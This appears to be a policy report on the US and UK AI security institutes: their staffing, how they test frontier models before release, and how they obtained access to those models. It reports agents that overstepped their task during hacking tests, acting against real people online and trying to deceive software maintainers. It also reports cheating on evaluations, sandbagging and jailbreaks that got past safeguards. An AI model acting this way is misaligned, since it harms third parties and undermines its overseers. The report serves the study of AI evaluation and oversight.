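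In December 2025 the institute was looking for software engineers, AI researchers, cyber experts and biologists, and it invited anyone with a passion for AI to register an interest. By 30 September 2026 none of the six teams was hiring. The only opening on the careers page was a research associateship with the Applied Systems team, through a National Academies programme that takes applications twice a year. Money may be part of the reason, since the modernisation loan covered fiscal years 2025 and 2026, and fiscal year 2026 ended that day. The institute also had no permanent director to decide whom to hire.

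### Three directors in four months

In April 2026 the administration chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the institute. He lasted four days, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The Washington Post reported that the White House removed Burns after realising he had worked for Anthropic, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* gives a milder account, in which the Commerce Department selected someone else while Burns was still in the process of joining.

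If the Post is right, Burns lost the job because of the same kind of industry experience that had helped qualify Christiano in 2024 and several of the UK institute's leaders. The UK managed such ties with conflict-of-interest rules, but in Washington a past job at a company out of favor with the government was apparently enough to end an appointment. This may have discouraged Anthropic researchers who were thinking of joining the government.

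The replacement, Chris Fall, was a science administrator who had spent nearly four years at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, and before that ran the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, according to MeriTalk. Fall resigned in July after three months, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) first reported. A Commerce official indicated that the department had never intended him to stay long, according to Quartz (2026), though the official may have said this to play down the resignation.

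Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, then became acting director. He had taken over NIST itself three weeks earlier and kept that job. The Commerce Department expected to announce a permanent director within weeks, but had not done so by early November. The UK institute also changed directors twice in about a year, but its interim director stayed until the government had filled the post.

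### Closer to the White House

In June 2026 the White House also ordered the institute to stop publishing evaluations and to send them through a classified process instead, according to The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), which credits the story to the Wall Street Journal. By then the institute had completed more than forty evaluations. The UK institute also withholds sensitive findings, but a general ban is harder to justify because it covers results that wouldn't help anyone carry out an attack. By August members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped.

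In October the administration was planning to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites The Information. They would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, whom Lutnick had invited to help manage the institute six months earlier, around the time of Burns's removal. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department for the move and wanted the institute's leaders closer to the administration's decisions about AI. Formally, the institute still reported to the director of NIST.

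Critics of the arrangement told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more money. The UK institute also moved closer to the head of government in 2026, but the whole institute moved, with four years of funding already set aside. The American plan would take three leaders away from a small team that had no permanent director and was not hiring.

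### Why the testing survived

The team's technical skills are plausibly part of the reason it survived the change of government. When the Trump administration wanted to know how good DeepSeek's models were, it already employed people who could find out. Recruiting such a team from scratch would have taken many months, as it did in Britain even with the prime minister's backing. An advisory board appointed by Biden would have been much less useful, because a new president can easily find advisers whose opinions he prefers. Cohen and Levinthal's idea of lockout also applies, since a government that had dismissed all its testers in early 2025 would have struggled to see by 2026 why it needed them.

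The institute had more in its favour than its staff. It worked on national security, which few administrations neglect, and an equally skilled team working on algorithmic bias, for example, might not have survived. Congress continued to fund the institute through NIST, an agency much older than the debate about AI safety. The AI companies had reasons to want a single point of contact in government. The models also became more capable, and Axios links the expansion of testing in May 2026 to officials' wish to understand the security implications of powerful systems before release. That pressure might have led the administration to build a testing team even if it had not inherited one, though it would have started later.

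Whatever kept the testing going gave the institute little independence. The White House could still remove a director within days, stop publication and take over part of the management while the engineers carried on with their evaluations. Their usefulness may even have made political control more attractive, because a government has more reason to classify important findings. Obernolte's proposal to write the institute into law as a permanent unit of NIST would make it harder to abolish. But a president could still choose its director and keep its results secret unless the law also covered appointments and publication.

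## How a government team tests a model, and what it learns by doing so

In November 2024 the British and American institutes published a technical report on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model had been in public use for four weeks, but the institutes had tested it before its release. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) described their tasks, scores and several of their own mistakes in enough detail for an outsider to follow the work from start to finish.

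The results are out of date as a measure of what AI can do, but the method has held up much better. The upgraded Sonnet failed all three hacking tasks that called for more than three years' professional experience. A year later, according to Computer Weekly, the UK institute's Frontier AI Trends Report described a model completing a task for which a person might need ten years' experience. By May 2026, according to UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*, two models had carried out a simulated multi-step cyber attack from beginning to end.

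The joint test covered biology, hacking, software and AI development, and the model's safeguards. Each institute ran its own tests, and they discussed their methods and how to interpret the results. They compared the new model with the previous version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, which were all already on the market.

### From a risk to a set of tasks

An evaluation starts with an account of how harm could occur. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which UK AISI published a month before the joint report, calls this risk modelling. Staff trace a path from an ability, such as writing a certain kind of code, to a harm, such as an attack on critical infrastructure, and then test the abilities along that path. If the concern is misuse by a novice, the test prompts should read like a novice's, and the testers might copy them from recorded sessions with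 real beginners.

Building detailed risk models often requires secret information about who might attack and how. UK AISI lists the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber security authority, and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory among the partners that inform its view of threats.

The institute also wanted to define in advance which results would count as crossing a dangerous threshold. In October 2024 this was still a goal, and the joint report did not set such a threshold.

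The UK team listed nine skills relevant to hacking, including finding vulnerabilities, working with networks and deceiving people into giving access, and tested the model on six. It used 47 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the agent must find a string of characters hidden in a target computer system. Experts inside and outside the institute wrote 32 of the challenges privately, and the other 15 came from a public competition. The private tasks could mimic a particular kind of misuse, and the model was unlikely to have seen the answers in training. The public ones came with records of human competitors' results. Reviewers then rated each task's difficulty on a scale from no skill at all to the abilities of a well-resourced state. They rated most tasks "technical non-expert" or "cybersecurity apprentice", near the bottom of the scale, and none at the two levels for states.

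The US team relied on public tests. It used Cybench, a set of 40 challenges from professional-level hacking competitions. For biology, it used multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench, which covers practical research tasks such as interpreting DNA sequences and troubleshooting laboratory protocols. For AI development, it used MLAgentBench, in which an agent tries to improve a machine learning program. Some of these tests still needed work. The team's engineers dropped four of the 13 MLAgentBench tasks because the starting code was missing or inadequate, rewrote the instructions for the rest, and fixed bugs in some of the Cybench challenges.

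The British team also borrowed tests, taking just over half of its families of software and reasoning tasks from METR, formerly ARC Evals. The institutes' staff did not write every test themselves, and much of their contribution was knowing which existing tests were worth using and what needed repair.

### Putting the model to work

A language model only produces text, so testers have to connect it to a computer to find out whether it can hack into one. Their software sends the model a description of the task, a list of the tools it may use and a record of everything it has done so far. The model replies with some reasoning and a proposed command. The software runs the command inside a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and adds the result to the record. This loop repeats until the model solves the task or reaches a limit. On Cybench the limit was 100 messages, and the software cut off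 any command that ran for more than three minutes.

The tools included a command line, a programming language and a file editor. For hacking tasks, the teams added software for reverse-engineering compiled programs. In the American AI-development tests, the agents could also use the internet to install any packages they needed.

Before the full evaluation, staff ran trials on a separate "development set" of tasks. They read the records by hand, looking for anything that had accidentally held the model back, and adjusted prompts and environments. Keeping these tasks separate from the test tasks matters because tuning prompts on the test tasks inflates the score.

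### Drawing out what a model can do

Testers use the term "elicitation" for the prompting, tools and tuning that bring out a model's full ability. It matters because, as *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains, completing a task proves that a model can do at least that much, while failing may only mean that the tester used it badly. An unskilled team will therefore tend to produce reassuring results.

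In the biology tests, the upgraded Sonnet without tools scored well below human experts on 600 LAB-Bench questions about DNA and protein sequences. When the US team gave the same model a programming environment with standard biology software, it scored slightly above the experts on the same questions. The team had also expected these tools to help with 33 questions about molecular cloning, but they made no clear difference there. The team knew the field well but still had to run the tests to find out where the tools would help.

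A score can also fail to show how close a model came to completing a task. The UK team had staff work alongside the model on three hacking tasks, giving hints or stepping in when it got stuck. In one task, the model consistently found two of three weaknesses but could not exploit the third, even with hints. In another, it worked out a correct plan but failed to carry it out. An automatic scorer gives both attempts zero, the same as a model that never gets started, even though a skilled criminal could do the missing step and leave the rest to the model.

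Some findings about elicitation go out of date. On Cybench, halving the limit from 100 messages to 50 lowered the upgraded Sonnet's success rate by less than one percentage point, so the US team thought a higher limit might add little. In 2026, UK AISI and the security company Irregular found that evaluators need large computing budgets per attempt to see what recent models can do in hacking tasks. A second British study found that raising the usual caps changes both the measured ability of agents and how fast frontier models seem to improve. An official who still relied on the 2024 joint report would by then have set the limit far too low.

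The institute was also preparing for models that fail tests on purpose, a behavior researchers call sandbagging. In 2024, *Early lessons* raised the possibility of someone manipulating a system to fail particular tests. By December 2025, the institute was trying out ten methods of detecting sandbagging.

Good elicitation depends on the company as well as the testers. UK AISI wanted to switch off each model's safeguards, train the model further, hold technical discussions with its developers, and test a version that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests. A tester who has only the public product will probably underestimate what a determined attacker could get out of it.

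### Scoring the runs

Capture-the-flag tasks are easy to score, because the agent either finds the hidden string or does not. The institutes usually counted a hacking task as solved if the agent succeeded at least once in ten attempts. This is reasonable for hacking, because an attacker can see whether an attempt worked and try again, but it raises the scores. On Cybench, the upgraded Sonnet succeeded in 26.5% of single attempts but solved 32.5% of the tasks at least once.

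Open-ended answers are harder to mark. Experts write a marking guide, another AI model applies it, and people check a sample of the marks. The UK team used this method when it tested safeguards with jailbreaks, inputs designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse. For most combinations of model, question set and attack, staff read at least 80 of the answers that the automatic marker had classed as harmful. They agreed with its marks more than 95% of the time, or more than 90% for one attack on the new model. Staff read everything from the agent tasks, but elsewhere they mainly checked answers already marked as harmful, so they could have missed harmful answers that the marker had wrongly classed as refusals.

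The safeguards did badly. A jailbreak that the UK team had developed against the older Sonnet got answers to 78% of the harmful questions in one public set on the first attempt, and to 98% within five attempts. Staff also checked whether the attack made the model less capable, since a jailbroken model that gives incoherent answers poses little threat, and found that its score on difficult science questions fell only from 60.6% to 60.1%. The US team used publicly available jailbreaks and got past the safeguards in most cases, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. The institutes gave Anthropic their initial findings before the release.

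### Baselines and error bars

The table gives the main capability results beside the best score from an earlier model, because a success rate means little on its own.

| Test | Institute | Tasks | Upgraded Sonnet | Best earlier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking, non-expert level | UK | 29 | 90% | 82% |
| Hacking, apprentice level | UK | 14 | 36% | 29% |
| Hacking, Cybench | US | 40 | 32.5% | 35% |
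| Improving machine learning programs | US | 9 | 57% | 48% |
| Software engineering | UK | 6 families | 66% | 64% |
| General reasoning | UK | 6 families | 47% | 35% |

The machine learning score runs from 0%, for the unimproved program, to 100%, for the best human result. The institutes give the earlier model's score as 48% in their summary and 46% in their detailed results.

The upgraded Sonnet looks better at hacking than earlier models in the British test and worse in the American one, but each difference is a single task. In the British test, it solved five of 14 apprentice-level tasks, compared with four for the earlier model. In the American test, which used Cybench, it solved 13 of 40 tasks, compared with 14 for the best earlier model.

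US AISI and UK AISI reported this uncertainty as a standard error, which is the spread of scores across tasks divided by the square root of the number of tasks. It indicates how much the result might have changed with a different selection of tasks. For the 14 apprentice tasks, it is about 13 percentage points, nearly twice the gap between the two models. NIST listed the 36% and 29% among the key findings in its public summary, but warned that small differences might fall within the margin of error. Someone in a minister's office can better judge how seriously to take that warning after seeing how few tasks each percentage is based on.

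The human baselines were rough as well. Biologists in the original LAB-Bench study could decline to answer, but the US team required the models to answer, so it gave the biologists the expected score of a random guess on each question they had skipped. For Cybench, the baseline was the time the first human team took to solve each challenge, and the first team to solve a challenge at a professional-level competition is not typical of people who hack computers. No model solved a challenge that had taken the first team more than 75 minutes, and the hardest challenge had taken almost 25 hours.

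The institutes called their findings preliminary because they had limited time, tested a narrow set of skills and spent much less on each task than a human expert would have cost. They had also tuned their agents mainly for the Claude models. That was sensible if the aim was to avoid underestimating the new Sonnet, but it made the comparison with OpenAI's models somewhat unfair. The UK team published nothing from its own biology tests, so outsiders saw only the American team's biology results.

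Both institutes have since worked on the statistics. NIST has published an argument that evaluators should state which statistical model they use to analyse their results. The UK team has released software that keeps a test running where uncertainty is high and stops it where the estimate is stable.

### What the testers knew that a reader would not

Problems with the test setup caused some of the agent's failures in the joint test. After running the full set of hacking tasks, the UK team discovered that changes to its infrastructure had made a programming tool time out, and that the agent could not easily find the name of the machine it was meant to attack. The team fixed both problems, and the agent's performance improved. In other cases the agent had found the flag but submitted it in the wrong format because the instructions were ambiguous, so staff checked the submissions by hand and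 counted these as successes. In the software tests, some records were labelled "incomplete", which did not show whether the agent or the equipment had failed. The team thought it had fixed most of these cases but could not rule out that some remained.

Companies rarely publish a score with an account of why the model failed particular tasks. An official who reads that a model solved a third of the tasks can't tell whether a broken tool caused some of the failures. Someone who has tested a model and traced a failure to a time limit knows to ask the company how many transcripts it read. This is a modest example of what Cohen and Levinthal call absorptive capacity.

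Test scores can also overstate an agent's skill if it reaches the answer by a route the testers did not intend. In July 2026 UK AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. The institute has therefore put a good deal of work into reading transcripts, the full records of what an agent did, and into software that helps people read them at scale.

Time is another thing that testers learn to estimate. In *Early lessons*, the UK institute described three tiers of testing, though it called them an ideal that it was still working towards:

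| Tier | Work involved | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests across many areas | A few days, or 1–2 weeks with checks and reporting |
| Standard | Elicitation by hand, new attacks on safeguards, some expert red-teaming | 1–2 weeks |
| Elevated | Full expert red-teaming, possibly studies with human participants | Several weeks |

A worrying result at one tier of testing triggers the next tier. The institute did not yet know how well results from the lighter tests predict results from the more intensive ones. If the lighter tests miss a dangerous ability, the institute does not run the tests that would have found it.

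A company may be about to release the model when it gives the institute access, so the institute does as much work as possible beforehand. Staff design the tests, get them reviewed and draft the report, including the form of the claims they expect to make. They leave only the final prompts and settings until they have access. UK AISI spent thousands of hours building its first sets of tests.

None of this proves that the testers have to be civil servants. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* says that METR also assessed the upgraded Sonnet, and a government could pay such an organisation to be ready at short notice. The government would get much of the same technical knowledge, though the expertise would remain with the contractor's staff. The stronger arguments for employing the testers directly are that they can work with secret information about threats, and that officials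 can still ask them questions long after a contractor would have delivered its report.

### Inspect and the engineering playbook

The UK institute turned some of this know-how into software that anyone can use. It released Inspect, its framework for building and running evaluations, as open source in spring 2024. An evaluation in Inspect has four main parts:

- The dataset is the list of tasks, each with a correct answer or guidance for marking.
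- The solver is the procedure for attempting a task, which can be a single prompt or a full agent loop with tools.
- The scorer compares the result with the answer, by exact match or with the help of another model.
- The sandbox is the isolated environment in which an agent's commands run.

In Cybench, the dataset is the 40 challenges and their flags, the solver is the loop of up to 100 messages, the scorer checks the flag, and the sandbox is a virtual Linux machine with security tools installed. Because these parts are separate, a tester can change one without changing the others. For example, to run the same questions with and without biology software, a tester changes only the solver.

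The American institute was an early user of Inspect, and its engineers adapted Cybench and MLAgentBench to run in it for the joint test. By November 2026 several other national institutes and independent evaluators had adopted it, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who think it could become the standard tool for public bodies, companies and non-profits. They expect that this would lower costs for new testing firms and give British ones an advantage, provided the government keeps paying to maintain the software.

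UK AISI has kept adding to its public testing tools. It released dozens of ready-made evaluations in November 2024 and a toolkit for sandboxing agents in August 2025. In June 2026 it published an engineering playbook, which made public parts of the wider research software behind its tests. Other institutes can now start from working infrastructure without having to rediscover every fault in the agent loop.

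Inspect is some of the best evidence for what an in-house team can produce. Engineers who run evaluations every week have a strong reason to build a good tool and fix it when it breaks, and other testers' willingness to adopt it is a better sign of quality than the institute's own account. There is also less reason for every government to build a team as large as Britain's, since a small group can do a lot with Inspect and the public tests. But if everyone uses the same software, a flaw in it could distort results in several countries at once. Users must also still make the most important decisions themselves, such as which threats to test for and whether an agent should have internet access.

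### When agents left the task

In late July 2026 the UK institute ran a challenge 122 times with seven models to compare two simulated computer networks that it used for hacking tests. In ten of the runs, an agent went beyond the task and acted against real people and organisations on the internet. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published on 4 August, counts 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive its maintainers. A maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

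The institute had given the agents internet access, so they had not broken out of the sandbox. It wanted them to be able to download tools, as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking to see the models' full abilities, and it had not told the agents what they must not do online. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the challenge seem impossible to solve within its limits. This fault was only part of the explanation, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed.

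On 28 July the institute's security staff noticed unusual traffic leaving one of the test systems. They stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had started on 25 July. The alert came from general security monitoring because nobody had set up a system to monitor the evaluation itself. The institute conceded that such a system might have caught the problem sooner.

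The incident does not reflect well on the team's risk management. The institute had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved. It already had fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, and it had published its sandboxing toolkit almost a year before. In April 2026 it had reported that an agent in one of its own sandboxes worked out which organisation was running it, and it published its report on cheating in cyber tests four days before the incident began. The institute had the expertise to see that capable agents look for unintended routes, but it had not yet changed the default settings of its riskiest tests to account for this.

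Other testers had made similar mistakes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking evaluations that an outside partner had built. Anthropic found one of these cases, from January 2026, only in August, because its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed it. Three days in the British case looks quick by comparison, but the UK institute had more reason to keep watch because it had chosen to provide internet access, whereas the models in Anthropic's cases had it by accident. Country News took the British incident as a sign of lax safeguards around agent testing in general, which seems fair.

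The institute published an account of its own errors within a week, named the models of two companies whose goodwill it depends on, and paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. Out-Law reported that some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off the developers' new tools, but the institute's response makes that seem unlikely.

UK AISI committed to making three changes before it resumed the tests. Staff would have to justify internet access for each test, and tighter controls would limit what an agent could reach. New monitoring systems would track evaluations as they ran and be able to block actions outside the task. Test designers would have to assume that an agent might exceed its instructions, limit in advance what it could do in that case, and check that the intended solution worked. Several of the institute's teams made these changes with support from the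 NCSC. On 1 October, UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that this first phase was complete and that most evaluation activity could resume. The most sensitive hacking tests had been on hold for about two months.

The team learned from the incident by running its own tests, which an advisory body could not have done. During the pause it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in simulations, and on 28 September it reported that the model attempted the same general kind of attack more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, rebuilt the original evaluation as a simulation to find out why the agents had acted as they did. In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 often concluded, without good grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise.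 It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar but less marked problems.

Järviniemi and colleagues advise other evaluators not to dismiss bad behaviour just because a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Nearly every evaluation is a simulation of some kind, so a company could easily use that excuse for an awkward result. Anthropic studied the transcripts itself. The institute also planned an independent review by METR, and the two were still working out its scope in August.

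## How the institutes obtained models before release

Developers shared unreleased models with the institutes because they had promised to or had signed voluntary agreements. No British or American law required Anthropic, for example, to let the two institutes test the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its launch in October 2024. In the United States from 2026, developers also had reason to fear what the government might do if they refused. How much the testers could learn about a model depended on what the company gave them.

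### What a company can give a tester

The most basic form of access is ordinary use of the model. Anyone with an account can send it questions and read the answers, and Whittlestone and Clark asked for no more than that in their 2021 plan. Ordinary use needs no special permission and lets testers see what the public gets. But testers can't start until the model is released, when attackers can use it too. Refusals also get in the way, because if a model declines to explain how to break into a network, the tester can't tell whether it could.

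Testers ask for versions with reduced safeguards. Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests and also run separate programs, called classifiers, that monitor conversations and block harmful ones. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation outside government, had three versions of OpenAI's model, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026): one with every safeguard in place, one with the biological classifiers turned off, and one with no biological safeguards.

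The most important finding came from the version with only the classifiers off, which rarely refused requests in a test about evading biological screening. The fully protected versions refused every time. An ordinary customer would not have noticed the problem, because the classifiers blocked requests that the model itself had mostly stopped refusing. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused all the requests.

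A model's abilities without safeguards matter even if the public never gets that version, because attackers find jailbreaks. They could also steal the model, and would then have no reason to run its safeguard classifiers. Butcher reports that Geoffrey Irving, by then the institute's former chief scientist, told The Guardian in October 2026 that AI companies' security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models.

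A company can also give testers access to internal documents, which can show how it trained the model, what its own tests found and how the safeguards work. A tester who knows what a classifier is meant to detect can start with its likely weak points. Records of the training data help show whether the model was trained on the test questions. But such documents contain trade secrets, and a company may hesitate to show them to someone on a 24-month contract who might work for a competitor next.

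The time a tester has before release determines how much of this it can use. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, sent preliminary findings four days later, got updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November, 22 days after SecureBio first received it. By the UK institute's estimates, three weeks is enough for a standard round of testing but tight for full expert red-teaming or a study with human participants. If testers find a problem in those weeks, the developer can still change the model before people are using it.

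### The promise of June 2023

In June 2023, at London Tech Week, Rishi Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain early or priority access to their models for research and safety. The department responsible had one frontier AI researcher at the time, and Britain had not yet tested any models. The companies probably agreed because Sunak was planning a world summit on AI and his government might one day regulate them.

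The promise was also vague. Early access could mean a month with an unprotected model or an ordinary account one day before public release. The agreement that nine companies reached at Bletchley in November was wider, covering tests both before and after release, but it did not specify which versions the companies would share or for how long.

The institute and the companies were still working out the details of testing in early 2024. In February the institute said it had begun testing models before deployment. The Financial Times reported the same month that companies wanted to know which tests the institute would run, how long they would take and what would happen if it found a problem. In April Politico reported that most of the leading laboratories had not yet let the institute test their newest models before release. The institute's statement and Politico's report are compatible if the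 institute was testing some companies' models while it waited for access to others.

The companies' questions were reasonable, and answering them required people who knew the tests. A department without such people could have kept reminding the companies of their promise, but it could not have told them how many days a hacking evaluation takes or what equipment it needs. This is probably when the technical staff first made a difference to access.

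In May 2024 the UK institute published results for five unnamed models. All five were already public, so the results did not show that the institute had early access. Better evidence came in June, a year after Sunak's announcement, when Anthropic launched the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet and said the institute had tested it before release.

### Signed agreements

In August 2024 the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that would give it access to their major new models before and after release. The agreements also covered joint research, and the institute planned to work with its British partner to give the companies feedback on safety. The tests of the upgraded Sonnet followed within weeks. In December the two institutes published a joint evaluation of OpenAI's o1, which they had also tested before release.

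Britain widened its agreements with AI developers in 2025. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) reports that the UK government had signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere, all including commitments to work with the institute. A separate research partnership with Google DeepMind provided for data sharing and joint publications. One of its subjects was how to monitor a model's written reasoning, which is hard to study from outside because companies often show customers only a summary.

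By that December, the UK institute had tested more than 30 models, up from the five in the results it published in May 2024. Beaumont's total does not separate models tested before release from those tested afterwards. The American institute had completed more than 40 evaluations by June 2026, but this figure can't be compared directly with the British count of models, because the institute may have evaluated some models more than once.

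In May 2026 the American institute signed agreements with three more developers, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements allowed it to test models before release, assess them again afterwards and do related research. The Commerce Department had also renegotiated the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the new administration's priorities, according to Axios. The announcement came a day after reports that the White House was considering requiring companies to clear new models with the government before release. That prospect gave companies a reason to sign a voluntary agreement, even if the institute's biology tests had not impressed them.

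### Did expertise earn the access?

The table sets the main events beside the size of the British technical team.

| Date | Event | UK technical staff |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Three companies promise the UK early or priority access | 1 |
| November 2023 | Nine companies agree to tests before and after release | not given |
| February 2024 | UK institute says it has begun testing before deployment | 23 |
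| May 2024 | UK institute publishes results for five released models | over 30 |
| August 2024 | OpenAI and Anthropic sign with the US institute | over 30 in May |
| December 2025 | UK total stands at more than 30 models | not given |
| May 2026 | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI sign with the US institute | over 100 in March |
| September 2026 | Anthropic does not submit Mythos 5.1 to the UK institute | over 100 in March |

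The beginning and end of this sequence count against the idea that the institutes gained access through their expertise. The companies made their first promises when Britain had almost nobody to carry out the tests, and Anthropic withheld a model when the British team was larger and more experienced than ever. The American institute had agreements with five of the leading developers, despite having about one-eighth of the British budget and probably far fewer staff. If companies signed mainly because of the quality of the team, one would expect the smaller team to have had more trouble getting agreements.

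The middle of the sequence is better evidence that the staff mattered. Companies kept coming back after the summit was over and Sunak had left office. They also cooperated more than good publicity required. Developers let the UK institute test models with their safeguards turned off, despite the risk of careless testing or embarrassing findings. A company that only wanted to look responsible could have given the institute an ordinary account a week early and put out a press release.

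Beaumont says developers kept cooperating because the institute's evaluations are rigorous, reproducible and based on realistic risks. He was the institute's director at the time, so he had an obvious interest in saying so. In September 2025, Anthropic similarly credited the British and American institutes with combining machine learning skill with expertise in national security, such as cybersecurity and threat modelling. Companies have reasons to flatter governments, but Anthropic's explanation is more specific than the usual praise. It suggests that the company valued this combination more than machine learning skill alone, which it already had plenty of.

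The British memoranda were broad agreements between the government and companies that hoped to do business in the country, and cooperation with the institute was only one part of them. OpenAI might have agreed to cooperate because it valued the tests or because it wanted the rest of the deal.

Politics seems to have produced the companies' promises, since they made some before the technical staff arrived. The technical team then seems to have turned those promises into useful access, which became deeper after 2023. Neither politics nor the team gave the institutes any way to insist when a company or another government refused.

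### Thirty days and an export ban

The United States took a more forceful approach in June 2026, when an executive order called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Thirty days would be about a week more than SecureBio had with GPT-6.2 Astra, and enough for a fairly thorough round of tests if the government had people ready to run them.

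On 12 June, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, without needing the company's consent. Export controls let a government stop goods, software or technical knowledge from reaching foreigners. The department worried that users could get around the models' safeguards (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). The restrictions amounted to a ban on foreign users, according to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic withdrew both models for everyone, presumably because it could not reliably tell which users were foreign, and restored them on 1 July.

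Any company invited to join the voluntary framework now knew that a competitor had lost its two best products for 19 days. OpenAI initially limited the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) cites a July CNBC report that the government was also deciding which organisations could use the companies' most powerful cybersecurity models. Until then, Anthropic had chosen which organisations could use Mythos through its Project Glasswing programme, and OpenAI had run a similar scheme called Daybreak. The White House described participation in the new system as voluntary, but CNBC's sources disputed this.

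The Lawfare analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice. That seems a fair description, though the system is unusually opaque compared with ordinary licensing, where applicants can read the rules. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, The Information reported.

The American government got the power to demand models from export law and from the fact that the companies are American, so it did not need a large technical team to obtain it. But a government that receives a model 30 days early gains very little if it has nobody to test it. By September, the US institute had six small teams, none of them hiring, so the government's power to demand models may have been growing faster than its ability to examine them. Britain, by contrast, had more than 100 technical staff but no legal power over the companies that made the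 models.

The June export ban was too short to reveal much about the British institute's position, but the institute's arrangement with the developer apparently remained in place. By late July, the institute was testing Mythos 5 with the developer's hacking filters switched off, which led to the incident that AISI (2026) later investigated.

### Autumn 2026

Anthropic launched its next models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, on 1 September. Jones, citing the Financial Times, reports that the company did not submit Mythos 5.1 to the UK institute, the first time it had bypassed the British testers. Anthropic said in its announcement that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations and that the company was working with the US government to extend access to partners in the US and abroad.

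Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the public with protections against misuse in biology and hacking, while vetted organisations could get Mythos 5.1, which had looser protections. British testers could use Fable 5.1 like any other customer once it was out, but they lost testing time before the launch and access to Mythos 5.1, which would have shown most clearly what the model could do in the areas they worried about.

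In the same week, the institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September and placed in its "critical" category for cybersecurity capability. So the danger of a model's hacking skills cannot by itself explain why the institute received this model and not the other.

On 24 September, Politico revealed that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the UK institute until the US government had tested them. According to Stan (2026), *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, whose head, Sean Cairncross, had also been helping to manage the American institute. A senior official told Politico that the aim was to secure US systems before the companies shared the models with partners. The official also gave a second reason, "because they're American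 companies", and described the review as existing policy for every new frontier model.

Two days before the story appeared, President Trump met the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, at the United Nations. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 that day, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counts this as the second time in a month that Anthropic declined to submit a model. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg.

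The request may not have caused Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. Butcher says it did and dates the request to September, but Anthropic launched the model on September 1, more than three weeks before anyone reported the request. The White House may have asked before the launch, with the press finding out only later, which would fit the official's description of a standing policy. Or Anthropic may have been following the system of government approvals that CNBC described in July. The British test of GPT-6 Astra doesn't rule out a standing policy, since the request was only to wait for the American review, and OpenAI may have completed that review in time.

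Another possible explanation is the UK institute's security incident in July, which mostly involved an Anthropic model. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) places the request among wider White House concerns about AI and cybersecurity after a series of incidents. But the official quoted by Politico did not mention the British incident, and OpenAI, whose model had also misbehaved in the July tests, was still willing to let the institute test Astra in early September. The incident may have weakened Britain's case in private, but the public evidence suggests that American policy was the reason for the request.

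Not having Mythos 5.1 set back the institute's hacking tests less than the headlines suggested, because its most sensitive cyber tests were on hold until the start of October. For most of the period when it lacked the model, it could not have run its full set of hacking tests anyway. The hold did not apply to its work on biology, safeguards and model behaviour.

### How Britain got access back

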